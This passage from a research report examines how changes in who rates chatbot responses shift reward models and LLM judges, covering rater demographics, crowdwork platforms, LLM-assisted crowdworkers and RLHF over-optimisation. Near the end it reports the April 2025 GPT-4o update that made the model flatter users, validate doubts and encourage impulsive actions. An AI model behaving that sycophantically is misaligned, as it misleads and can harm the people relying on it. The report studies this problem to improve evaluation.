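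For POPQUORN (2023), 262 people rated the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 to 5, and 506 people rated the politeness of 3,718 emails. The paper reported differences by the raters' age, race and gender. DICES (2024) is closer to the work of AI raters, since its raters judged whether a chatbot's side of a conversation was safe. In its smaller version, 104 people each judged nearly all of the same 350 conversations, so differences between raters can't come from which conversations they saw. Both datasets were later used as test data in the dispute over demographics described below.

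PRISM (2024) had 1,500 participants from 75 countries write their own prompts, score up to four chatbot responses on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continue the conversation with the model they liked best. The UK and US samples, of 300 people each, matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the full sample leaned white, Western and English-speaking.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recontacted 530 of these people about two years later. Daily use of language models among them had risen from 5% to 32%, but 92% agreed that the description of good AI behaviour they had written in 2023 still fitted. This is evidence against large changes in preferences within a group, and unlike the kidney-allocation study described earlier, it comes from people rating AI. However, it covers stated wishes rather than choices between responses, and the third of participants who came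 back may have steadier views than the rest.

The same experiment measured how much individual taste matters. The team tuned one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and a second that also learned a profile of each participant. The participants then talked to both without knowing which was which. Compared with an untuned model, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points higher on a 100-point scale and the individually tuned model 5.8 points higher, so about three quarters of the gain required no knowledge of who the participant was. Much of the shared taste was for length, with an extra 100 characters raising the odds that a participant would choose an opening response by 57%. However, the individual profiles were based on only about 46 ratings per person, and more data per person might have revealed larger differences.

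### Ratings from more countries

Most of the raters so far live in the US or the UK, but annotation work often moves between countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset motivated by this concern. It includes a survey of 15,000 people across five countries, with a nationally representative sample in each. Participants picked their favourite from a set of responses that differed along one of the two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions, traditional versus secular values or survival versus self-expression. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 language models to compare the models' default answers with people's choices in each country.

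*PALMs* (2026) uses the dataset to train a separate model for each country, with 105,999 preference pairs for the US, 192,696 for India and between 92,000 and 98,000 each for Brazil, France and Italy. It first machine-translates the Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian material into English, so that differences between languages are not mistaken for differences between countries. A team comparing vendors in two countries must also decide whether to translate. Translation makes the comparison cleaner, but it discards any preference about how an answer reads in the original language, which may be much of what the new raters contribute.

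D3CODE (2024) covers more countries but has a narrower task, rating the toxicity of online comments. The version that Maurer and colleagues analysed contains 139,379 ratings by 4,309 people, with around 32 ratings per comment. It is useful for studying rater changes mainly because it is large enough for researchers to split into two complete pools and compare them.

### The case against demographics

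A group's average rating is a poor guide to how any one member will rate. If white raters find a dialect more toxic on average, many of them still won't, and assuming that each of them does is the ecological fallacy. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographics help to predict people's ratings. They trained a model on 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

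The shared layers made no significant difference. The model's F1 score for women, a measure of accuracy that counts toxic and non-toxic comments equally, was 62.2 without the gender layer and 62.3 with it. When the researchers assigned people to groups at random, it was 62.4.

This was a demanding test because the model had already learned from about 22 of each person's own ratings, so demographics could help only by adding information those ratings lacked. A team that has just hired a new vendor has no such ratings, and might hope that age and nationality would be a reasonable substitute.

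*Beyond Demographics* (2025), by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, covers that situation and reports more discouraging results. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to predict ratings by 2,614 people in the US on five tasks, using DICES for one and POPQUORN for two. When the training data included other ratings by the same people, adding their age, gender, race and education improved the model's predictions, and adding an arbitrary ID number improved them much more. When the data included no ratings by those people, demographics barely helped. The researchers traced the earlier improvement to raters with a unique combination of traits, for whom a description such as "Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a degree" identifies one person. For common combinations, there was no consistent gain.

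Maurer and colleagues raise a statistical objection to POPQUORN's original findings. Its 13,036 offensiveness ratings came from 262 people, about 50 each, and some people are harsher than others about everything. If the raters in one age group happen to include several harsh ones, an analysis that treats every rating as independent will mistake their habits for an effect of age. The remedy is to give each rater a personal baseline in the model, known as a random intercept. With that one addition, every significant effect disappeared:

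| Rater group in POPQUORN | Difference in rating (standard error), no rater baselines | Difference in rating (standard error), with rater baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 25 to 29 | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) |
| Aged 60 to 64 | +0.20 (0.05) | +0.19 (0.18) |
| Black or African American | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) |

The differences are relative to a reference group, on the five-point scale. They barely change, but their standard errors grow about 3.6 times. Since the information in a sample falls with the square of the standard error, the 13,036 ratings are worth about as much as 1,000 independent ratings for estimating group differences. For a team comparing two vendors, the number of raters can matter more than the number of ratings. HUMAINE largely avoids this problem because participants made roughly one comparison each on average.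 Its 119,890 judgments come from five questions about each comparison.

POPQUORN has too few people to distinguish a gap of half a point from no gap, so the corrected analysis doesn't show that the groups agree. For people aged 25 to 29, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to almost zero.

### Why a weak predictor can still change the winner

Suppose that 55% of younger raters and 45% of older raters prefer response A. In an evenly mixed pool, age explains 1% of the variance in votes, and guessing each vote from the rater's age is right 55% of the time instead of 50%. Age therefore helps little in predicting individual votes, but a change in the pool's age mix can still switch the majority from A to B. If the share of younger raters drops from 80% to 30%, as in the earlier example, support for A falls from 53% to 48%.

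Much of the dispute arises because Orlikowski's experiments concern predictions about individuals, while a reward model learns averages. In the 2023 paper, Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group membership can serve as a base rate for individual decisions. With a 10-point gap and this change of pool, though, the majority preference can switch only on pairs where the old pool was within 5 points of an even split.

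The number of pairs with similar quality depends on the material. Teams prefer to have raters compare responses from a single family of models. These responses are often similar in quality, so small differences between groups of raters matter most there.

The gaps also vary by topic. When Maurer and colleagues added features of the text to their POPQUORN analysis, no rater characteristic had a reliable effect by itself, but the number of hateful terms in a comment raised its offensiveness score more when the raters were older. In a second dataset, on hate speech, older people gave lower scores than younger ones among the more conservative raters, but higher scores among liberals. Averaging over politics would therefore make age look unimportant. HUMAINE's model adds its age and politics adjustments together, so it could not have represented this kind of pattern.

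Political content shows the same unevenness. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people label social media posts about US elections and measured how strongly the labels were associated with demographics using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Most values were small, between 0.07 and 0.15 for education and area of residence. The largest was 0.27, between a rater's political ideology and the label "speculation". This makes sense because judging whether a claim about an election is speculative depends on what the rater already believes. The significance tests treat about 3,000 labels as independent, so they may overstate certainty for the same reason that POPQUORN's did.

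The comments behind the null result in Orlikowski et al. (2023) were toxic in a broad sense, and the authors would expect demographics to help more where the texts attack groups that the raters belong to. Earlier work they cite found, for instance, that LGBTQ raters tend to judge homophobic content as more toxic than others do.

Matching the new pool to the old one on demographics would not remove every such difference. Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's raters into two halves with similar backgrounds and tested each half for effects of rater traits and text features. Both halves had rated the same comments under the same guidelines, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. Some of the mismatch is due to the cut-off, since an effect can just pass the test in one half and just miss it in the other. Even so, the two halves did not respond to the same features of the text,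 and this comparison is about as close as published work comes to replacing a pool of raters with a demographically identical one.

The only rater characteristic that had an effect by itself in both halves was an attitude, the weight people give to protecting the vulnerable from harm. In another of the four datasets, the only characteristics that mattered in all three subsamples were people's views of the comment itself, such as whether they were fine with seeing it, and these are close to being the rating itself. A team may therefore learn more about its new raters from a short questionnaire on relevant attitudes than from their age and gender, although nobody has tested this on a change of annotation vendor.

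### How well reward models carry over to new raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, includes an early test of how well reward models predict the choices of labellers who supplied none of their training data. OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on data from four and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted about 72% of choices by labellers who had supplied training data and about 70% of choices by the held-out group.

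A loss of 2 to 3 points is reassuring because it shows that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But the test was mild, since OpenAI had hired all of these labellers for the same project and given them the same instructions. A new vendor's raters may come from another country, have different training and read the guidelines differently, and randomly splitting one workforce can't reproduce those differences.

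More recent studies instead start with a finished reward model and look for the people whose views it resembles. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven open reward models score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. A similarity score of 1 means that a model's distribution of answers matches a group's perfectly.

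Alignment depended more on the reward model than on the group. On questions built from PRISM, alignment with participants as a whole ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. But the groups that the models resembled most were largely the same across models. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67 across all groups, 0.91 across income groups and 0.83 across political parties, but only 0.30 across ethnic groups. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

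That is a surprising result for models trained largely on chatbot ratings, and the method might explain part of it. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to every answer produces an almost even distribution, which most resembles the opinions of the most divided groups. High alignment could therefore result from nearly uniform scores rather than similar preferences. The reward models were small and open, and Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. Describing a target group in the prompt had almost no useful effect on the models.

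*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses a more direct design. It builds a reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, South Africa and Israel, from the PRISM ratings of people who live there. It then checks whether each model ranks the answers to international survey questions in the same order as that country's respondents. A lab could borrow this design and train one reward model per vendor. It would still need to test the models on ratings of responses, because a model that matches a country's opinions on world affairs may not predict which chatbot answers people there prefer.

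*Rejected Dialects* (2025), which examines how reward models treat African American Language, notes that little information is available about who annotated most reward datasets. Without it, it is hard to tell whether a reward model leans towards one group because of its raters, the text its underlying language model was trained on, or the responses the raters had to choose between.

### Whose judgments LLM judges resemble

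If an LLM judge agrees more with some groups of raters than others, the underlying model is the more likely source, since many judges never train on ratings. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four small open models label offensive and hateful posts, and looked at cases where a model chose a label that no human had chosen. They summarised each model and each human rater by the typical size of their mismatches, then counted how many members of each demographic group were among the quarter of raters closest to the model. Chance alone would put 25% of each group there. With profiles built from three of the four datasets, the share was about 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa.

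Lai and colleagues suspect that all four models absorbed a shared bias from similar training text, but the evidence for this is thin. Their method reduces each person to three numbers, and the figures are almost identical for every model and dataset. That could also happen if the method were picking up something about the raters and little about the models. When the researchers built the models' profiles from the same dataset as the human raters, the pattern broke down, and young men from sub-Saharan Africa were among the groups closest to one of the models.

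The study of personal dilemmas gives firmer evidence about how language models behave where people disagree. On dilemmas that split the human raters evenly, each of the 25 models Taubenfeld and colleagues tested tended to recommend the same action, with average agreement above 91% across repeated answers. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The models were giving advice rather than grading it, but if judges behave the same way, they will be most one-sided on the items where a change of raters can flip the majority. Using a panel of judges from several companies would then do little to reduce the one-sidedness.

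### Where a change of raters should matter most

No published study has tracked a reward model or judge through a change of rater vendor and compared how much its agreement with human preferences fell on different tasks. But the evidence on rater groups gives some idea of which tasks to check first.

Open-ended conversation is probably the common task most affected by a change of raters, because it combines close comparisons with a measured age gap. HUMAINE's results suggest that style is part of the reason. Magistral Medium, the young Americans' favourite, ranked second of 28 for how smoothly it conversed, but seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust and safety. A reward model trained on young raters' preferences might credit fluency much more than older raters would.

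When the raters change, average scores for offence, hate and politics may barely change, while scores for posts about a particular religion, party or minority change a lot. The overall agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to these shifts. A rater pool that matches the population is also a poor guide if only two or three raters judge each item. Maurer and colleagues recommend, for example, that many women of different backgrounds rate texts containing slurs aimed at women.

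General safety comparisons are also fragile because they often end in ties. In HUMAINE, participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, against 10% for the overall winner. The result therefore depends on the roughly one-third of participants who noticed a difference, and a new pool might notice different things. Ties also become more common with age, rising on task performance from 32% among people aged 18 to 34 to 39% among those over 55. If an interface has no tie option, some undecided people will presumably choose more or less at random, so a reward model will learn smaller preference margins from an older pool even if tastes are the same.

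Ratings should depend least on a rater's age or politics when the task has a checkable answer, such as arithmetic or code that either runs or fails. Raters' skill can still matter on these tasks. If a vendor's raters can't follow a proof, they will reward confident wrong answers, and none of the demographic categories in these studies would reveal the problem. On other tasks, detailed guidelines should also reduce disagreement between raters, because they sharply raised agreement in the hate-speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues.

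## Changes in annotation platforms, workforces and user bases

Differences between groups of raters affect a proxy only when the mix of raters changes. The clearest recent case was Amazon's permanent closure of Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid online tasks, on 30 September 2026. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), the closure also removed its workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Amazon Augmented AI, two services that companies use to label data and have people review a model's output. Teams that still relied on Mechanical Turk had to find other raters.

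Mechanical Turk's customers had little time to compare the old raters with the new. Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* dates the first headlines to 25 August and reports that only a fraction of workers and customers saw the banner announcing the closure. A customer who read the news that day had 36 days to have Mechanical Turk workers and their replacements rate the same responses, a comparison that is now impossible, as it is for Michigan's phone survey.

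Raters from different sources differ in age and nationality, and also in how carefully they read, how consistently they answer, and whether they write the answers themselves.

### Attention and repeatability

Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, measured how consistently workers answered a questionnaire on mobile phone habits in 2024. The questionnaire presented each of eight statements twice, in different words. Workers who read the statements should answer both versions similarly, so the correlation between a worker's two sets of answers measures that worker's repeatability. The questionnaire also contained five attention checks, one of which asked workers to rate their agreement that a person diagnosed with cancer "is likely to feel glad".

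Among workers hired without restrictions, fewer than 20% passed all five checks, and the average correlation was 0.11. Among "Masters", workers whom Amazon had selected for good past performance, at least 90% passed and the correlation was about 0.7. Many researchers instead required an approval rate of at least 95% on past tasks, but this made almost no difference. Customers rarely reject work, so nearly every worker meets the threshold.

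Removing the careless workers afterwards helped less than one might expect. When Shimoni and Axelrod kept only the unrestricted workers who had passed the two arithmetic checks and the two easier common-sense checks, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.16. Keeping only those who passed all five checks raised it further, but it remained below 0.5, and this excluded more than four in five workers. A second experiment with 647 new people and a questionnaire on boredom gave similar results.

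Masters were also older, averaging 45 years old, compared with 33 for unrestricted workers. A team that switched to Masters to get more careful ratings would also have made its pool older, and the age difference alone could have changed the ratings of open-ended conversation.

Suppose a share q of the answers in a pairwise task come from people clicking without reading, and the interface shows the two responses in random order. Then

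recorded preference for A = (1 − q) × true preference for A + q × 50%

With q at 40%, a true preference of 70% shows up as 62%, and a reward model fitted to these votes learns a margin of 0.49 instead of 0.85. An existing proxy that agrees with attentive raters 75% of the time would agree with this pool only 65% of the time, so it would look worse even though the attentive raters' preferences had not changed.

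The same few sources of participants do best in most comparisons across platforms. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) found that participants on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks than those from Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* found that Mechanical Turk workers did reasonably well on the attention checks researchers use most often, but most failed a less familiar one. Experienced workers may recognise the common checks. If so, a high pass rate is weak evidence of careful rating.

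Rater pools that give better answers can be less representative of the population. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* covers 13,053 people. Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026), who review such comparisons in *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, summarise its main result as a trade-off between the two. Prolific and CloudResearch supplied better answers from less representative people, while the survey panel Lucid supplied worse answers from more representative people. Mechanical Turk did badly on both. A team that moves from Prolific to a panel may therefore get closer to the population it cares about but receive noisier ratings, and its agreement rate will reflect both changes.

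Raters can also change when a team stays with one supplier. Cohen and colleagues list several changes within platforms. Low-quality answers became notably more common on Mechanical Turk from mid-2018. Attentiveness fell on Mechanical Turk and Lucid after the COVID-19 pandemic began. In July 2021, a blogger recommended Prolific to an audience of mostly young women as a way to earn money, and the influx distorted the platform's demographics. Panel companies are even less predictable because they invite several suppliers to bid for each study, so two orders from one company can reach different people. A team that logged only the platform's name would have had no record of any of these changes.

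### Crowdworkers who answer with language models

Some of the people who provide ratings now have an LLM do the work. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made the first estimate of this in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from human ones written before ChatGPT existed. It classified between 33% and 46% of the new summaries as ChatGPT's, depending on how strict they made it. The sample contained only 46 summaries, and the confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%.

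*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 161 workers used LLMs to summarise text. Summarising is close to a worst case for LLM use because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot. The follow-up also found that LLM-written summaries resembled one another more than human ones did.

By the summer of 2025, Prolific and Mechanical Turk had diverged. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on both platforms, with about 50 people on each. They counted respondents as suspected LLM users if they admitted using one, copied a survey question and pasted in outside text, or pasted something into every open question. By that definition, 8% of Prolific respondents and 84% of Mechanical Turk respondents were suspected LLM users.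 On Mechanical Turk, 41% also came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

The copying rule has to be fairly strict because almost a third of respondents copied or pasted something at least once, often for innocent reasons. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question, which is best read as an upper limit.

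Xu and Malkin found nobody using an AI agent, a program that operates the browser and completes the survey by itself. Agents have since become easy to obtain, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for them on seven platforms in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on commercial agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16% of these people failed some of the tests, which online would have wrongly flagged many people as agents. Zhang and colleagues kept the five tests that people almost always passed and agents often failed. One flagged text that appeared too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Another set a task that is easy for an AI and very hard for a person. Two used instructions in transparent text, which only software would read, and the last was Google's reCAPTCHA.

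| Source of respondents | Failed at least one of the five tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

The difference between Zhang and colleagues' 41% and the 84% in Xu and Malkin's survey may reflect what each study measured rather than an improvement in Mechanical Turk in its last year. Xu and Malkin counted people who pasted in text from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues designed their tests to find agents, and they accept that the tests may miss people who use an LLM to improve their own answers.

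The tests never detected an agent built with full knowledge of them. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and the survey paid $1, so Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would use one this way. The cost is less of a deterrent in AI annotation, where a single long task can pay well over six dollars.

Efforts to stop workers from using LLMs have had mixed results. On Prolific, asking workers directly not to use LLMs and showing the source text as an image cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell, but 29% of respondents gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Disabling copy and paste also removed the researchers' best clue to who was using an LLM.

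### How LLM use distorts an agreement rate

All these studies used surveys or writing tasks. None measured LLM use among people comparing two chatbot responses, where the main output is a click and there may be no text to inspect.

Xu and Malkin's results suggest that raters' clicks should be checked separately from their written answers. Among suspected LLM users, 67% answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots all got it right. Xu and Malkin attribute this to people using a chatbot for the open questions and clicking through the rest without much thought. If preference raters do the same, their written justifications will look excellent while their choices are close to random, and a team that checks quality by reading the justifications will be misled.

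Raters who copy the choice itself from a chatbot cause the opposite problem. Suppose an LLM judge agrees with people's own choices 75% of the time and with choices copied from a chatbot 92% of the time. If copied choices go from none to 20% of the data, the judge's measured agreement rises to 78%. If its agreement with people who still choose for themselves also fell to 71%, the overall figure would stay at 75%. A team that watched only for falling agreement would notice neither change. Agreement between raters would probably rise too, because people copying from similar chatbots tend to agree, which would make the human baseline look more reliable than it is.

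Zhang and colleagues showed that suspected AI responses can shift an average rating. When they asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, those who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk sample averaged 2.33 and the people tested in person averaged 0.86. Removing the suspected AI responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. Because the question was about AI use itself, it was unusually likely to reveal a shift.

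### New vendors and specialist raters

Large labs get most of their comparisons from managed workforces, and they change those too. In September 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, moved from generalist to specialist annotators. Such a switch changes what raters can notice. Suppose one answer explains clearly but wrongly whether two drugs are safe to combine, and another explains it correctly but in dense prose. Generalists might prefer the clear answer 65% of the time and pharmacists 10% of the time. That gap would be far larger than any of the demographic ones, and it would appear only on questions where specialists know something generalists don't.

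Specialists have no obvious advantage in judging warmth, length or tone. A reward model trained on generalists' ratings could therefore fail badly on medical questions while still tracking the new specialist raters' preferences in everyday conversation.

Changing vendors also replaces people in blocks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that large AI companies hire through a small number of vendors, whose workers may share a region, a schedule and a set of house rules. Ratings from one team, like repeated ratings from one person, then carry less information than their number suggests. If each person gives one rating, a standard formula from survey sampling puts the effective sample size at

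N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where N is the number of raters, n is the size of each team and ρ is the correlation between ratings within a team. With 1,000 raters in teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 48. Nobody has measured this correlation for preference raters, so 0.1 is only an illustration. The formula also answers a particular question, namely how well the data represent raters in general. A lab that only wants to know how its current team rates can still rely on all 1,000.

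### Raters whose working conditions change

A lab can keep the same raters and still receive different ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that long periods of stressful work change what raters reward. They use "rater state" to mean a person's current mood, attention and self-control, as opposed to lasting traits such as age or politics.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe two ways in which raters might become strained. Vendors may move the same workers between comparing chatbot responses and moderating violent or abusive content, which is known to be distressing. Or the comparisons themselves may be distressing, because some prompts are about self-harm or abuse. They expect strained raters to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional sympathy and are slow to turn to practical advice.

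The effect of rater strain can be calculated much like that of a change in rater composition. If a fraction f of the ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises those raters' preference for a sympathetic response by δ, the overall preference for it rises by f × δ. For example, if strain affects 20% of ratings and adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53%, and the reward model learns a margin of 0.12 in favour of the sympathetic response.

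The usual check on a reward model would not detect this. Developers test whether the model predicts held-out ratings, but those ratings come from the same strained people, so a model that had learned the shift perfectly would score higher than one that had not learned it.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, none of which has been tested. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating responses grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records of who rated what and when, which only the labs and vendors hold. If the preference stayed stable after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

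They propose that outsiders audit finished models. The audit uses 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases, and measures how early and how strongly the model offers validation. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The pilot can show whether the measurements are reliable, but not whether raters' working conditions matter, especially because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu's training. If the later stages are more effusive, the most likely source is another language model.

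A lab with its own raters could run a stronger test at little cost. It could show raters the same comparisons at the start and end of a shift, randomly assign some raters to view distressing material in between, and check whether their choices move in a consistent direction. The experiment would need ethical review because it deliberately exposes people to the harm it studies.

### Users who choose the product

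Ratings from a product's own users come from people who chose to use the product and then chose to click a rating button. Both choices depend on what they think of its answers.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Half of them like agreeable answers and approve of 80% of what they get. The other half find such answers irritating and approve of 30%. Overall approval is 55%. If 100 of the irritated users leave, approval among the remaining 900 is 58%. If the users who like agreeable answers also give feedback twice as often as the rest, recorded approval is 66%. The user base has lost some dissatisfied people, but nobody has changed their mind.

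A team that trains on this feedback will make the chatbot more agreeable, which may drive out more of the people who dislike agreeableness. The proxy itself helps cause this change in the user base, so it is closer to Lucas's argument than a change of vendor is.

The proxy represents the original 1,000 users badly, though it may represent the remaining ones quite well. The users whose clicks could reveal the error have stopped clicking.

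### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can mislead a developer even without such a loop, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

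OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can reverse which answer scores higher. In a made-up example, a flattering answer scores 0.4 below a candid one on the primary signal and 1.0 above it on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has 20%, the candid answer wins by 0.12. Changing the weights to 70% and 30% makes the flattering answer win by 0.02, and training will then push the model towards flattery.

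OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company thought each change may have contributed. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the error more generally as too much focus on short-term feedback. The clicks were therefore one of several suspected causes, and OpenAI published no experiment that isolates their effect.

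Most checks before release were favourable. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. The A/B tests relied on much the same evidence as the new reward signal, including thumbs-up clicks from ChatGPT users, so they were unlikely to expose a weakness in it. Testing a reward model on held-out ratings from its own raters has the same limitation.

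Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The experts and users rewarded different things, but they also had different jobs. The testers were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written standard, which discourages sycophancy. Users only reported whether they liked an answer. OpenAI did not say how many testers objected, and more of them seem to have been concerned with tone and style than with sycophancy.

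The approval signal diverged from its target in this episode, but that does not show that the users had changed. OpenAI reported no shift in who was using ChatGPT or clicking the buttons that April, and the same 500 million weekly users could have produced the failure once their clicks carried more weight. A preference for agreement is also not limited to product users. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of existing preference datasets in which people tended to choose responses that matched a user's views.

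OpenAI did mention one slower change, that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. The questions had changed, and possibly the people asking them had too. Flattery does more harm in an answer about leaving a marriage than in one about formatting a spreadsheet, so the same reward model can become more dangerous as users' questions change.

As one remedy, OpenAI planned an "alpha" test for users who wanted to give feedback before a release. The test should catch problems that metrics miss, but its volunteers are another self-selected group, so OpenAI would need to check their approval against that of ordinary users.

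### Why training against an out-of-date proxy enlarges the error

A proxy that lags behind its raters by a few percentage points does limited damage if a team uses it only to compare finished models. It does much more when the team trains a model to score highly on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, rewards high scores and applies a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the ideal case, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk set out, the result is

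odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^(preference margin / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty allows more optimisation, so the same margin has a bigger effect.

In the earlier example, the old raters preferred A 56% of the time and the new ones 46%, which corresponds to margins of 0.24 and −0.16. If the starting model produces A and B equally often, it will end up producing A at these rates:

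| Penalty λ | Trained on the old raters' margin | Trained on the new raters' margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 17% |

With the strongest penalty, the model reproduces the vote shares, and the old proxy's error stays at 10 points. With the weakest penalty, the 10-point difference between the raters grows to a 75-point difference in what the model writes. The new raters only mildly prefer B, so they lose little on any single response, but nearly every response is now the kind they like less.

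Training also makes the error harder to find. If a team draws pairs of responses at random from the starting model, half of the pairs will contain one A and one B, but only 15% will once training has raised the rate of A to 92%. The new raters then have fewer chances to show that they prefer B.

Labs often repeatedly collect comparisons of the latest model's responses, retrain the reward model and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained reward models of 70 million and 160 million parameters to copy it. A fixed reward model becomes unreliable as training proceeds because the language model starts to produce text unlike the reward model's training data. Fresh comparisons in each round reduced this problem,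 but the gains shrank after about three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Wolf and colleagues got by far the best results when they retrained the reward model on the comparisons from every round so far, but their simulated rater's preferences never changed. With new raters, this method could backfire. If a lab collects equal amounts of data in each round and its raters change before the fourth, A might get 56% of the votes in each of the first three rounds and 46% in the last, for an average of 53.5%. The retrained reward model would still favour A, even though it was trained on a full round of votes from people who prefer B.

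Replacing a stale reward model may not undo its effects on the language model. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the original language model in each round was robust, while continuing from a later version often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Nobody has tested whether the same holds after a change of raters. If it does, a lab that discovers late that its reward model is stale would have to go back to a version of the language model from before it was trained on that reward model.

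## Collecting overlapping ratings before and after a change

A lab can compare old and new raters directly only while both are available, as the Michigan survey and the closure of Mechanical Turk showed. A lab that knows when a vendor's contract ends can plan the overlap.

### What to record with each rating

Some facts cost almost nothing to store with a rating and are very hard to reconstruct a year later.

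| Record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Rater identifier (a stable pseudonym) | Fifty ratings from one person look like fifty people's opinions |
| Rater's group, if the rater consents | A composition change looks the same as a within-group change |
| Platform, vendor and any subcontractor | Nobody notices when a panel company changes its supplier |
| Version of the instructions | A new reading of the guidelines looks like a new preference |
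| Interface, including the answer options and the order of the responses | Removing the "tie" button looks like a change in taste |
| Date and time | A sudden change looks the same as a gradual one |

Teams should also record how they chose each item, its full text, which models wrote the responses, and the proxy's version and score. They should keep every individual rating, because a merged label doesn't show how each rater voted.

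Raters' instructions include the written guidelines and any rulings that managers at the annotation vendor make when raters ask them questions. The client needs a copy of these rulings. NAEP (the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US programme that tests samples of school pupils) keeps a similar record. After each round of testing, it adds notes on how its trainers handled unexpected types of answer, so that later trainers apply the scoring guide in the same way.

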